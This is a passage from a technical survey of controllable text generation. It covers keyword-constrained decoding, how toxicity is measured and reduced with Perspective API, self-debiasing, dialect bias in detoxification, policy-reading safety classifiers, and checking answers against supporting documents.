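Some of the guided outputs are good. For "mower", "push", "lawn" and "mow", LLaMA-2-13B-Chat wrote "She pushed the mower across the lawn to mow the grass." Others are not. Given "scroll", "sunglass", "tattoo", "hair" and "hold", it wrote about a woman who used one hand to keep her hair in place and "scroll-sunglass-tattooed her arm" with the other. Given "piece", "throw", "air", "pumpkin" and "pick", it wrote "She picked up a piece of air and threw it pumpkins".

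The tattoo sentence scores 100% for coverage if the program splits words at hyphens. With greedy decoding, the same model described a woman who tied back her hair, sang karaoke and showed off her tattoos. That sentence scores only 60% because it leaves out the scroll and the sunglasses, but it describes something a person might do. CommonGen is meant to test whether a model can connect the words in a plausible scene, and the greedy sentence clearly does that better.

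Like the checker, the satisfaction score can miss misused words, since it rewards words shared with the description almost regardless of how the text uses them. Only the model's own probabilities penalize nonsense. Tu and colleagues found that every weight they tried from 1 to 10 raised Falcon-7B-Instruct's coverage, but too large a weight hurt performance.

A bare list of the keywords would score 100% on coverage, so coverage works better as a minimum requirement than as a goal. *THOUGHTSCULPT* (2024) tested a method that revises drafts and searches among them on a harder version of CommonGen, with 20 to 30 required words per sentence. With GPT-4, the method reached 99.1% coverage, but the researchers still needed a separate comparison to judge whether the sentences used the words appropriately.

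### Enforcing the words with logic

For keywords, a logical formula can replace the description. In Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, the requirement to use "run", "team", "field" and "drill" would become

$$(\text{run} \lor \text{runs} \lor \text{ran} \lor \text{running}) \land (\text{team} \lor \text{teams}) \land \dots$$

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A sentence satisfies a bracket if it contains any of the words inside, so the user can accept inflections or synonyms by listing them. For a recipe, "beef" could stand in for "steak". The formula can also exclude words.

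The system then looks for the text *y* that maximises

$$P(y \mid x) - \lambda' \sum_i (1 - C_i)$$

where *C*ᵢ is 1 if the text satisfies bracket *i* and 0 otherwise. This resembles Tu and colleagues' objective, but an exact count replaces the language model's estimate. The search sorts partial sentences by which brackets they have already satisfied and keeps good candidates from each group. Without this step, the beam would fill up with sentences that used the easy words early and then had nowhere to put the difficult ones.

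Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 covered 8.3% of the CommonGen keywords with beam search and 96.0% with NeuroLogic. NeuroLogic also raised fine-tuned BART's coverage from 95.0% to 98.7%. Lin and colleagues found that an older method of constrained decoding lowered BART's coverage from 97.35% to 84.78%, so the effect of constrained decoding depends heavily on how the search is designed.

However, NeuroLogic does not guarantee that every required word will appear, even though it starts from a strict formula. It only penalises missing words, and the search may not find a sentence that uses them all. *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints* (2023) therefore classes it as soft constraint decoding.

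Ctrl-G, the system in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), guarantees that the output contains the required keywords. For each keyword, it builds an automaton that accepts any text containing one of the keyword's inflections, then combines these automata into one that accepts only texts with all the keywords. Like FUDGE, it favours tokens after which the finished text is likely to comply. It calculates this likelihood using a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model trained to imitate the language model, instead of FUDGE's classifier. The calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model.

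*Meta-Ctrl* (2026) explains why the guarantee holds even though the imitation is imperfect. The calculated probability is zero whenever no continuation of the allowed length could satisfy the constraint, so the system never chooses a token that makes compliance impossible. A poor imitation makes the sentences less natural, but they still contain the keywords. On CommonGen, Ctrl-G covered every keyword, and in nearly all comparisons its sentences were closer to the human-written ones than those of FUDGE and NeuroLogic A\*esque.

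The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the automaton, which tracks every combination of keywords that could have appeared so far. There are 32 combinations for five keywords and more than a million for twenty. The approach doesn't require generating text from left to right. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) uses automata with diffusion models, which can fill in tokens in other orders.

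An automaton checks only strings of tokens, so it can require "run" or "ran" but not that someone in the sentence is running on foot. A natural-language description can express that requirement but doesn't guarantee that the text will meet it.

### Writing the constraint as a pattern

In *Toward Unified Controllable Text Generation via Regular Expression Instruction*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) specified keywords in a form between a sentence and a formula. The prompt contains a pattern in which the keywords alternate with blanks, and the model has to write out the whole sentence with the blanks filled. With "stood", "field" and "looking" in the pattern, one output was "The player stood in the field looking at the batter". A program converts the pattern into a regular expression, a standard notation for searching text, and uses it to check the output. If the output doesn't match, the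 model tries again.

Patterns gave GPT-3.5 no advantage when the only requirement was to include keywords. With eight worked examples in the prompt, its coverage was 98.6% with patterns and 98.9% with ordinary instructions, which also produced sentences closer to the human-written ones. Patterns were much more reliable when the sentence also had to be an exact length. FLAN-T5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on such patterns, covered all the keywords, but it could make up to 512 attempts at each sentence.

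These figures are not comparable with those of NeuroLogic or Tu and colleagues, because Zheng and colleagues took the exact form and order of the keywords from a human-written sentence. The model was therefore given the fact that "stood" came before "field", and working out such details is part of what CommonGen is meant to test. The notation requires a fixed order because it cannot express keywords that may appear in any order. People writing CommonGen sentences hardly ever kept the order in which they saw the words, so a user who has to fix the order in advance may rule out the most natural sentence.

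### How many keywords current models can include

Including a few required keywords is no longer hard for many models. *THOUGHTSCULPT* reported in 2024 that many models reached at least 90% coverage on CommonGen when given one worked example. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included the required keywords 98% of the time when that was the only instruction. Ai2, the institute that developed IFBench, counts required keywords among the benchmark's easy constraints.

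IFScale tests models with 10 to 500 required keywords. Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models instructions of the form "Include the exact word", with words taken from company filings. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were nearly perfect up to at least 150 keywords, but no model included more than 68% of 500. When there were many keywords, most errors were words left out altogether.

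A word's place in the list also affects whether a model includes it. In IFScale, models were more likely to miss words near the end, especially with 150 to 200 keywords. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes an earlier study with 3 to 20 required words in which GPT-4 favoured words early in the list, while LLaMA3-8b favoured late ones.

In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the original test and found that current models included all 500 words. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) extends the list to as many as 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words on a list of 5,000. Claude also refused some prompts, apparently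 because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words, so Arize had to remove suspicious words from the vocabulary.

With long lists, including every keyword again conflicts with writing something sensible. IFScale rejects bare lists of words and has a language model judge whether each report is coherent. Most models' reports stayed coherent as the number of keywords grew, but those of o3 and o4-mini fell below the threshold for a plausible report. With 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword. CommonGen sentences are about as dense, but their keywords come from an existing description of a scene. In Arize's tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through a very long list and replied that it could not fit 4,000 exact terms into a coherent report. The test counts this as a failure, though a manager who wanted a readable report might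 prefer that reply to a report containing all 4,000 terms.

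## Banned words and toxicity

Developers sometimes ban a list of words to keep text from being toxic. A short program can enforce the ban exactly, but toxicity depends on how words are used, so the list will let through some toxic texts and block some harmless ones. Automatic toxicity classifiers catch more of the toxic texts but also make errors.

| Text | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Sensible reader |
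|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to hunt you down!" | Allows it | Usually flags it | A threat |
| "Some patients have pain during sex." | Blocks it | May flag it | Harmless |
| "The mayor apologised for calling her a bastard." | Blocks it | May flag it | A harmless report of an insult |
| A friendly message in African-American English with no swearing | Allows it | May flag it | Harmless |

Schick and colleagues compared self-debiasing with a widely used list of 403 banned words and phrases. The list includes "sex" and "nudity", but also phrases with ordinary uses, such as "tied up" and "make me some". A help desk that used it could not write "Sorry, all our agents are tied up at the moment." The filter sets the probability of any token that would complete a listed entry to zero. This guarantees that no entry appears, which a natural-language description cannot do, but it does not restrict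 what the model generates with the remaining words.

### How researchers measure toxicity

Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found problems with this definition. The people who labelled Perspective's training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of the definition, although the published wording requires both. Toxic comments also do not reliably drive people away. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there.

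Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the standard test, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and used Perspective to score their toxicity from 0 to 1. They then picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that range and cut each one in half, using the first halves as 100,000 prompts. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic.

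A model continues each prompt 25 times, and Perspective scores every continuation. Researchers usually report two numbers:

- Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they make a model look much more toxic than its typical output is. GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.48. A model would get the same result if each continuation had an independent 2.6% chance of being toxic, because 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ is about 0.48.

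In Gehman and colleagues' tests, a word filter lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability only from 0.48 to 0.43 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.81 on toxic ones. Further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 0.23 and 0.59, respectively. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had a model of 1.4 billion parameters write up to four drafts, then returned the first that a toxicity classifier passed, or the least toxic if none passed. This reduced the model's toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic ones.

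### What a Perspective score means

Gehman and colleagues treat a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, and few real collections have that proportion. In such a dataset, a score of 0.9 would mean nine-to-one odds that a text is toxic. In a collection where one text in twenty is toxic, the same score would mean a probability of about 32%.

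Perspective was also built for comments, and its scores match people's ratings less closely on text from language models. Gehman and colleagues rated small samples themselves, and their ratings had a correlation with Perspective's scores of 0.83 on web text and 0.65 on GPT-2's output. Perspective also makes some obvious errors. In an example from Schick and colleagues, it gave a continuation about putting a semen sample in a glass tube a 79% chance of being toxic and a 95% chance of being sexually explicit. It gave "I'm not a big shot" and the few words before it a 76% chance of being a threat.

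Comparisons between papers from different years are also unreliable because Jigsaw retrained its toxicity classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which nearly halved the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in a well-known toxicity ranking. An apparent improvement from one paper to the next may therefore result from a change in the classifier.

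Researchers will soon be unable to run these tests because Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that users will get no direct help moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but they cannot use the archive to score a new model's output.

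### Self-debiasing on the hardest prompts

Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing, which suppresses words that a description of unwanted text makes more likely, on 1,225 especially difficult prompts. Five models had each produced at least one extremely toxic continuation of every prompt. GPT2-XL wrote one continuation per prompt, so these percentages are ordinary rates, not results for the worst of 25 continuations. The average covers six attributes that Perspective scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks.

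| Method | Toxicity | Profanity | Threats | Average of six | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 61.1% | 53.5% | 16.2% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Filter of 403 words | 44.5% | 34.8% | 15.4% | 27.2% | – |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 39.1% | 11.3% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 29.2% | 7.8% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 24.6% | 6.7% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
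| Self-debiasing with keywords, λ = 100 | 36.9% | 30.8% | 8.9% | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| Filter and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 36.5% | 29.0% | 11.7% | 22.2% | – |

On average, the word filter did slightly better than self-debiasing at λ = 10. It cut profanity by about a third but threats by only a twentieth, since people can make threats entirely out of ordinary words. Self-debiasing at that setting reduced every attribute by 22% to 30%. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

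For the keywords row, the researchers replaced the full descriptions with eight short labels, including "rude", "racist" and "violent". Even at λ = 100, the labels did worse than the full descriptions at λ = 50, and perplexity was slightly higher. GPT2-XL could evidently use more of a description than a single key term. As in the self-diagnosis tests, the comparison somewhat favours Perspective's own wording, because Perspective did the scoring. For instance, none of the eight labels referred to swearing.

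Schick and colleagues also had three people judge each continuation of 100 of the prompts, with and without self-debiasing at λ = 100. By the raters' judgments, the average rate of the six attributes fell from 25.2% to 12.7%, while by Perspective's scores it fell from 43.8% to 19.7% on the same prompts. Self-debiasing therefore roughly halved the rate by both measures, although Perspective's rates were much higher than the raters'. The raters also found the self-debiased text slightly more fluent and coherent, despite its higher perplexity.

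Self-debiasing can still fail to remove a very predictable threat. One prompt quotes a police report in which a man swears at a mother and then says "and I". GPT2-XL continued with "'m going to kill you", and self-debiasing at λ = 10 left this continuation unchanged. This may be because the penalty depends on how much a word's probability rises, and a word already at 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05. At λ = 10, such a word would still have about 92% of the probability after the penalty and rescaling.

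The method perhaps should not have changed this text, because a crime reporter needs to be able to quote a threat. Someone who wants a model to quote threats could leave them out of the descriptions. Schick and colleagues consider this an advantage of their approach, and suggest that a crime novelist could allow violence while still suppressing other unwanted language. But a description of "a threat" does not distinguish making a threat from reporting one. The user would have to write that distinction into the description, and a model as small as GPT2-XL might not be able to apply it.

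### Guiding Falcon and Alpaca away from rudeness

Tu and colleagues used their satisfaction score with the description "This will be a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment". A continuation that fits this description should lose points, but their formula adds the score. They never say that they reversed the sign for toxicity, but they probably did, because toxicity fell in their experiments.

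They tested two instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on 1,000 prompts, comparing guided decoding with ordinary nucleus sampling. The last column shows the number of different three-word sequences divided by the number of words, a measure of how varied the outputs are.

| Model | Decoding | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
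| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 0.371 | 0.215 | 0.843 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Guided | 0.287 | 0.125 | 0.762 |
| Alpaca-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 0.272 | 0.140 | 0.745 |
| Alpaca-7B-Instruct | Guided | 0.235 | 0.108 | 0.574 |

If continuations are independent and all prompts are equally risky, Falcon's improvement amounts to lowering the chance that any one continuation is toxic from about 1% to 0.5%. That is a good result for a score that had been only a little better than chance at ranking pairs of toxic and less toxic continuations.

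The loss of variety makes the result harder to interpret, because less variety alone can improve both toxicity measures. A model that gave the same answer 25 times would have one chance to produce something toxic, not 25. Tu and colleagues call the loss minor, but Alpaca's outputs lost almost a quarter of their distinct three-word sequences, while toxicity improved only modestly.

The guided outputs may also have been shorter, which would leave less room for an insult. For Falcon, the equivalent figure for single words rose from 0.549 to 0.583. Shorter texts would produce this pattern, because they repeat fewer words but have fewer three-word sequences for their length. A 20-word text has 18 such sequences, or 0.9 per word, while an 8-word text has 6, or 0.75 per word.

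Guidance does not have to reduce variety. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, replaced the written description with 100 artificial tokens and trained these to make the model write toxic text. In effect, the tokens are a description that no person can read. At each step, the system computes

$$p(w) + \alpha\,\bigl(p(w) - q(w)\bigr)$$

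where *p*(*w*) is a word's ordinary probability, *q*(*w*) is its probability after the artificial tokens, and α is the guidance weight. It then sets negative results to zero and rescales. With α at 5, the toxicity probability of GPT2-large on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.520 to 0.115. Variety did not fall, and perplexity rose only from 25.5 to 27.5.

Training the tokens took about 160,000 toxic comments, whereas anyone can write a description in a minute. The comments and Perspective, the classifier used to score the results, both came from Jigsaw. This gave the tokens an advantage, because they were trained and tested on the same organisation's idea of toxicity.

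### Dialect and mentions of minorities

Detoxification can make a model worse at handling harmless text by or about minorities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured how well it then predicted non-toxic tweets. With the method from *Plug and Play Language Models*, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in the comparison dialect, which they call White-aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

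Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African-American English and White-aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on tweets in African-American English than on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. With GeDi at the strongest setting tested, the ratio was almost 400. This figure exaggerates the practical difference, because perplexity can rise enormously when a method pushes a few words close to zero probability. But people who compared GeDi's continuations with ordinary GPT-2's also preferred GeDi's for staying on topic only half as often for prompts in African-American English as for prompts in White-aligned English.

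Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments these methods rely on. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for rudeness, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of minorities become associated with toxicity. A classifier can then learn to treat the dialect or the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, and guided decoding avoids both. They cite a Microsoft chatbot called Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

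Welbl and colleagues found much the same with their own model. They removed from its training data every document that Perspective scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the documents. The model trained on the rest was worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially tweets in African-American English and text about women and ethnic minorities. Perspective still scored some of its continuations above 0.5, and 30.2% of those contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring output of strongly detoxified models to be harmless, so past a certain point, lowering the score further mainly removes harmless text.

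One reply is that some of this loss is intended. Members of a group may use a slur among themselves in a friendly way, but Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model belongs to no group and should not use such words. This answers only part of the objection, because a model also has to interpret what people write to it. Xu and colleagues worry that speakers of African-American English would have to change how they write to get a useful answer.

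Human ratings also weaken the claim that detoxification leaves a model more toxic towards speakers of African-American English. After the strictest filtering of the training data, human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 for prompts in African-American English and 0.04 for prompts in White-aligned English, which is no real difference given the small samples. The Perspective classifier gave toxicity probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14, so the apparent disparity came from the classifier. However, the model had still become worse at predicting African-American English.

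Welbl and colleagues also point out that the trade-off need not be permanent, since less biased classifiers should reduce it. Researchers would then need a reliable way to tell whether it had gone, and perplexity can miss serious bias. Suppose a filter keeps only a share ε of the texts about women and all of the others. The filtered probability of a text is never less than ε times its original probability, so for a text of *n* tokens the loss per token, which is the average negative log-probability, rises by at most

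$$\frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If the filter discards 99% of texts about women and each has 100 tokens, the loss rises by no more than 0.046 per token. A researcher looking only at the loss could easily miss the filter's effect.

A written description avoids the biased labels, but the model learned what "rude" means from web text, which is also biased. Xu and colleagues expected prompt-based methods to have the same problem. The closest evidence on self-debiasing comes from Schick and colleagues, who used descriptions of discriminatory text with three BERT-type models and tested them for social stereotypes. Bias fell on average but rose for sexual orientation in all three models. They suggest that the test may be at fault, because it pairs sentences such as "You can't trust gay guys at all" with the same insult about straight guys, and both are discriminatory. The test does not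 cover dialect, so it neither confirms nor refutes Xu and colleagues' prediction.

Removing toxic text from training data could also undermine methods that rely on descriptions, because a model must be able to recognize rudeness to avoid it. When Welbl and colleagues applied their strictest filtering, the F1 score of a toxicity classifier built on the model's internal activations fell from 0.78 to 0.73. They warn that this could weaken self-debiasing.

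### Toxicity in chat models

Requests for clean text had little effect on the older models in these experiments. *UniDetox* (2025) found that a safety message before the prompt did not make GPT-2 XL less toxic, which fits Wang and Demberg's finding that a request for polite language made GPT2-large worse. Instruction tuning and safety training have since changed this. Tu and colleagues left LLaMA-2-13B-Chat out of their toxicity experiment because its toxicity probability was already about 0.01 without guidance. By comparison, guided decoding had lowered Falcon's toxicity probability only to 0.125.

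Developers now mostly test whether a model refuses when a user asks for hateful or threatening text. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from such tests for its open model gpt-oss-120b, with language models judging whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policies. On an older test, 99.6% of answers to requests for hateful content were acceptable, but OpenAI says its recent models do so well on this test that it no longer shows progress. On a harder test with longer and less direct conversations, 89.5% of answers were acceptable for non-violent hate, 89.8% for threatening hate and 83.2% for threatening harassment.

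These results are not comparable with those on RealToxicityPrompts, where a model may start insulting people without being asked. They do show that the difficulty now lies in requests that the user leads up to over several turns. A chat model rarely swears when asked for a recipe, but it may still write a threatening message after such a build-up. Judging that answer requires deciding what is acceptable, for example in a crime novel, and a rudeness score is not enough to decide this.

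### Classifiers that read a written policy

A newer kind of classifier takes the definition of unacceptable text as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that receive a written policy along with the text and reason about how the policy applies before classifying the text. Developers can change the policy by editing it, whereas an ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained when the policy changes.

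This extends self-diagnosis by replacing the phrase with a policy and using a model trained for the task. A help-desk manager could write that insults aimed at the customer are unacceptable, but that quotations and swearing about a situation are fine. "Damn, that sounds awful, let's get it fixed" would then pass. The manager could also exempt medical language and news reports, and state that dialect is not evidence of rudeness.

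Such classifiers still make many mistakes. In OpenAI's main test, the models judged each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the model it was trained from. Under this strict scoring, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, for example, would score about 47% if its errors were independent.

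On ToxicChat, a public collection of user messages to a chatbot, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 score of 79.3% and GPT-5 had 81.0%. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Policy-reading models are also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which texts its internal version examines. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches, according to OpenAI's announcement. Running such a model on every candidate token during decoding would be impractical for most purposes, but checking finished drafts is much more realistic.

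Developers can read the model's reasoning to see how it reached a verdict, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning may include invented material that does not reflect the policy. A model that behaves well may still be unable to explain or detect bad behaviour. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, asked small models to answer questions without relying on stereotypes, and separately asked them whether a text stereotyped a particular group. When a model avoided a stereotype, it also gave the right diagnosis in at most 67% of cases, while guessing between yes and no would be right about half the time.

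Hartmann and colleagues accept that a written policy gives a classifier some of the context that Perspective lacked, but they point out that whoever writes the prompt then defines toxicity. Two researchers could both report a toxicity rate of 2% and mean different things by it. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the prompt and settings, using open models with fixed versions, and relying on human labels where possible. A policy also cannot supply missing facts. For example, a classifier can apply a rule that allows friends to use a reclaimed slur with each other only if it has information about who is speaking and to whom.

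## Agreement with supporting evidence

A text has evidence alignment if a given document supports its claims. Alignment depends only on how the text relates to the document, so an aligned text can still be false, incomplete or irrelevant to the question.

### Support, truth and completeness

Suppose a user asks "Who built the Eiffel Tower, and when did they finish it?" The system finds a brochure with a misprint: "Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower in 1899." The real year is 1889.

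| Answer | Does the brochure support it? | Is it true? | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gustave Eiffel's company finished it in 1899." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Gustave Eiffel's company finished it in 1889." | Only the builder | Yes | Yes |
| "Gustave Eiffel's company built it." | Yes | Yes | Half of it |
| "It is about 330 metres tall." | No | Yes | No |

A system that enforces both evidence alignment and completeness will give the first answer, including the misprint. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) warn in *KCTS* that their method for keeping text faithful to a source does not check whether the source is true, so a false source will probably lead to false text.

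Tests differ in how they score the second answer, which is only half supported. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a test that fails a whole answer for a single unsupported claim. ALCE, a test from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), scores each sentence separately, so the answer would get no marks if it stated the builder and the year in one sentence, but half marks if it used two. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) presents a system for checking citations in scientific writing and distinguishes direct support from partial overstatement, topical relatedness and irrelevance.

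A model can easily avoid unsupported claims by saying very little, so incomplete answers need a separate check. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the model replies that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The document supports this, but the answer fails FACTS Grounding because it barely addresses the request.

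### Checking support with entailment

A document entails a claim if a reader who relied on the document alone would conclude that the claim is true. Developers train natural language inference models to recognise this relation between two pieces of text. ALCE uses one called TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters, to check answers that cite 100-word passages. For each sentence in an answer, ALCE joins the cited passages and uses TRUE to test whether they entail the sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that pass.

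Citation precision measures how many citations are necessary. A citation fails if its passage alone does not support the sentence and the other cited passages together do. This can unfairly penalise a passage that supports part of the sentence, since TRUE only outputs yes or no. TRUE's outputs matched human judgements 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision.

ALCE measures correctness separately. For ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, a language model extracts three claims from each reference answer, and TRUE checks whether the system's answer entails them. This check does not use the cited passages, so a model can score well from memory alone. The table shows how much the two measures can differ for ChatGPT, in per cent.

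| ChatGPT on ELI5 | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from five retrieved passages | 12.0 | 51.1 |
| The same, keeping the best-supported of four drafts | 11.4 | 69.3 |
| Answers from memory, with citations added afterwards | 18.6 | 15.5 |

ChatGPT gave more correct answers without the retrieved passages than with them. Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages reduced its accuracy, and that the answers it generated without passages were often correct but unlike anything the search had found, which made them hard to match with a citation.

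Keeping the best of four drafts raised citation recall by 18 points. Gao and colleagues used TRUE both to choose the drafts and to score them, which could have inflated the gain, so they also had people judge a sample. On ELI5, recall rose by 8.9 points in the human judgments and 10.2 in TRUE's scores. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with several short answers each, it rose by only 4.6 points in the human judgments, compared with 8.6 in TRUE's scores.

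Research can also be poor even when the rate of support is high. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent. In one setup, the sources supported 58.1% of the agent's cited claims, but its recall was only 39.6%, measured against the papers that human authors had cited on the same subject.

### Using the document as the description

Tu and colleagues steer a model towards a document by putting the document in place of the description *C*. Their satisfaction score is the average log-probability of the document's tokens when the document follows the answer. They also tried a list of claims as *C*.

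Negation is a hard case for this score. "The drug reduced pain" and "The drug did not reduce pain" share almost every word, so either sentence makes a report about the drug and pain relief more probable. A model that perfectly distinguished the two meanings would still give the report a higher probability after the sentence that agrees with it, but that difference may be small compared with the effect of the shared words, especially in the modest models that Tu and colleagues used. In their ranking tests, even the better models often placed the unsupported claim higher.

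Sensitivity to shared words is more useful for names and numbers. If a passage contains "1889", an answer containing "1889" makes the model assign that token a higher probability in the passage. The score favours the right year only because the model tends to copy, which is crude but often good enough.

The score is also weak at detecting invented additions, because when an answer makes the document more probable, adding an invented sentence may not lower that probability much. ALCE's correctness measure doesn't penalize such additions either.

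Tu and colleagues tested the method on ELI5 and ASQA, giving the models three retrieved passages per question. Their main results cover only questions whose passages support the reference answers. The table gives correctness in per cent.

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Guided by the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct, ELI5 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Vicuna-13B, ELI5 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 26.3 |
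| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, ELI5 | 47.9 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct, ASQA | 22.7 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| Vicuna-13B, ASQA | 13.5 | 11.9 | 14.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, ASQA | 20.9 | 23.1 | 24.6 |

Guidance beat beam search every time, but mostly by less than three points. With greedy decoding, ChatGPT scored 64.9% on ELI5 and 70.3% on ASQA. Answering an ELI5 question took 63.2 seconds with guidance, 22.1 with beam search and 10.2 with greedy decoding.

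On all the ELI5 questions, including those with unhelpful passages, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat scored 17.9% with beam search and 19.4% with guidance. Having suitable passages therefore matters far more than guidance does. Vicuna's score rose from 10.0% to 16.2% with guidance, a bigger gain than on the selected questions. This is unexpected if guidance works by drawing answers from the passages, since some of them are unhelpful here. Guidance may also have made Vicuna's answers longer or kept them on topic, and either could help them cover more of the reference claims.

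Tu and colleagues then replaced the documents with the claims themselves. Vicuna's score on the selected questions rose from 26.3% to 41.5%, while LLaMA-2's fell from 50.3% to 48.5%. The claims come from the reference answers, and the correctness measure looks for the same claims, so the search used information that a real user wouldn't have. LLaMA-2 still didn't benefit. Either the score used in the search was a poor guide to whether an answer contained the claims, or the search rarely had a suitable continuation to choose from.

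Human raters also found more of the reference claims in the guided answers. On 30 ELI5 questions, they found 70.0% of the claims in the guided answers, 67.0% in the beam search answers and 63.7% in the greedy ones. With three claims per question, the gap between guidance and beam search is about three claims out of 90, which could easily be chance. Both TRUE and the raters checked whether the answers contained the reference claims, not whether the passages supported the answers, so none of these results measures evidence alignment directly.

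A sample answer about the difference between American retirement accounts shows why this matters. One passage says that Roth 401(k)s and Roth IRAs differ in whether they require withdrawals, but doesn't say which does. The guided answer says that 401(k) plans require withdrawals after age 70½ and that IRAs do not. The passages support neither claim, and the second is false for traditional IRAs. The beam search answer makes the narrower claim that *Roth* IRAs don't require withdrawals during the owner's lifetime, which is true but also missing from the passages.

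### Comparing predictions with and without the document

Context-aware decoding runs the model twice at each step, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it for models that rely too much on what they learned in training. It favours words that the document makes more likely:

$$\tilde{p}(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \left( \frac{p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

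Here *c* is the document, *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is the next token and α is the guidance weight. The formula moves the model away from the predictions it makes without the document. Dekoninck and colleagues used a formula of the same form to move away from toxic text.

In Shi and colleagues' example, the document says that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina has won, LLaMA still answers "Two" instead of "Three", partly because its training data is out of date. The table illustrates this case with invented probabilities, rescaled over these two words only.

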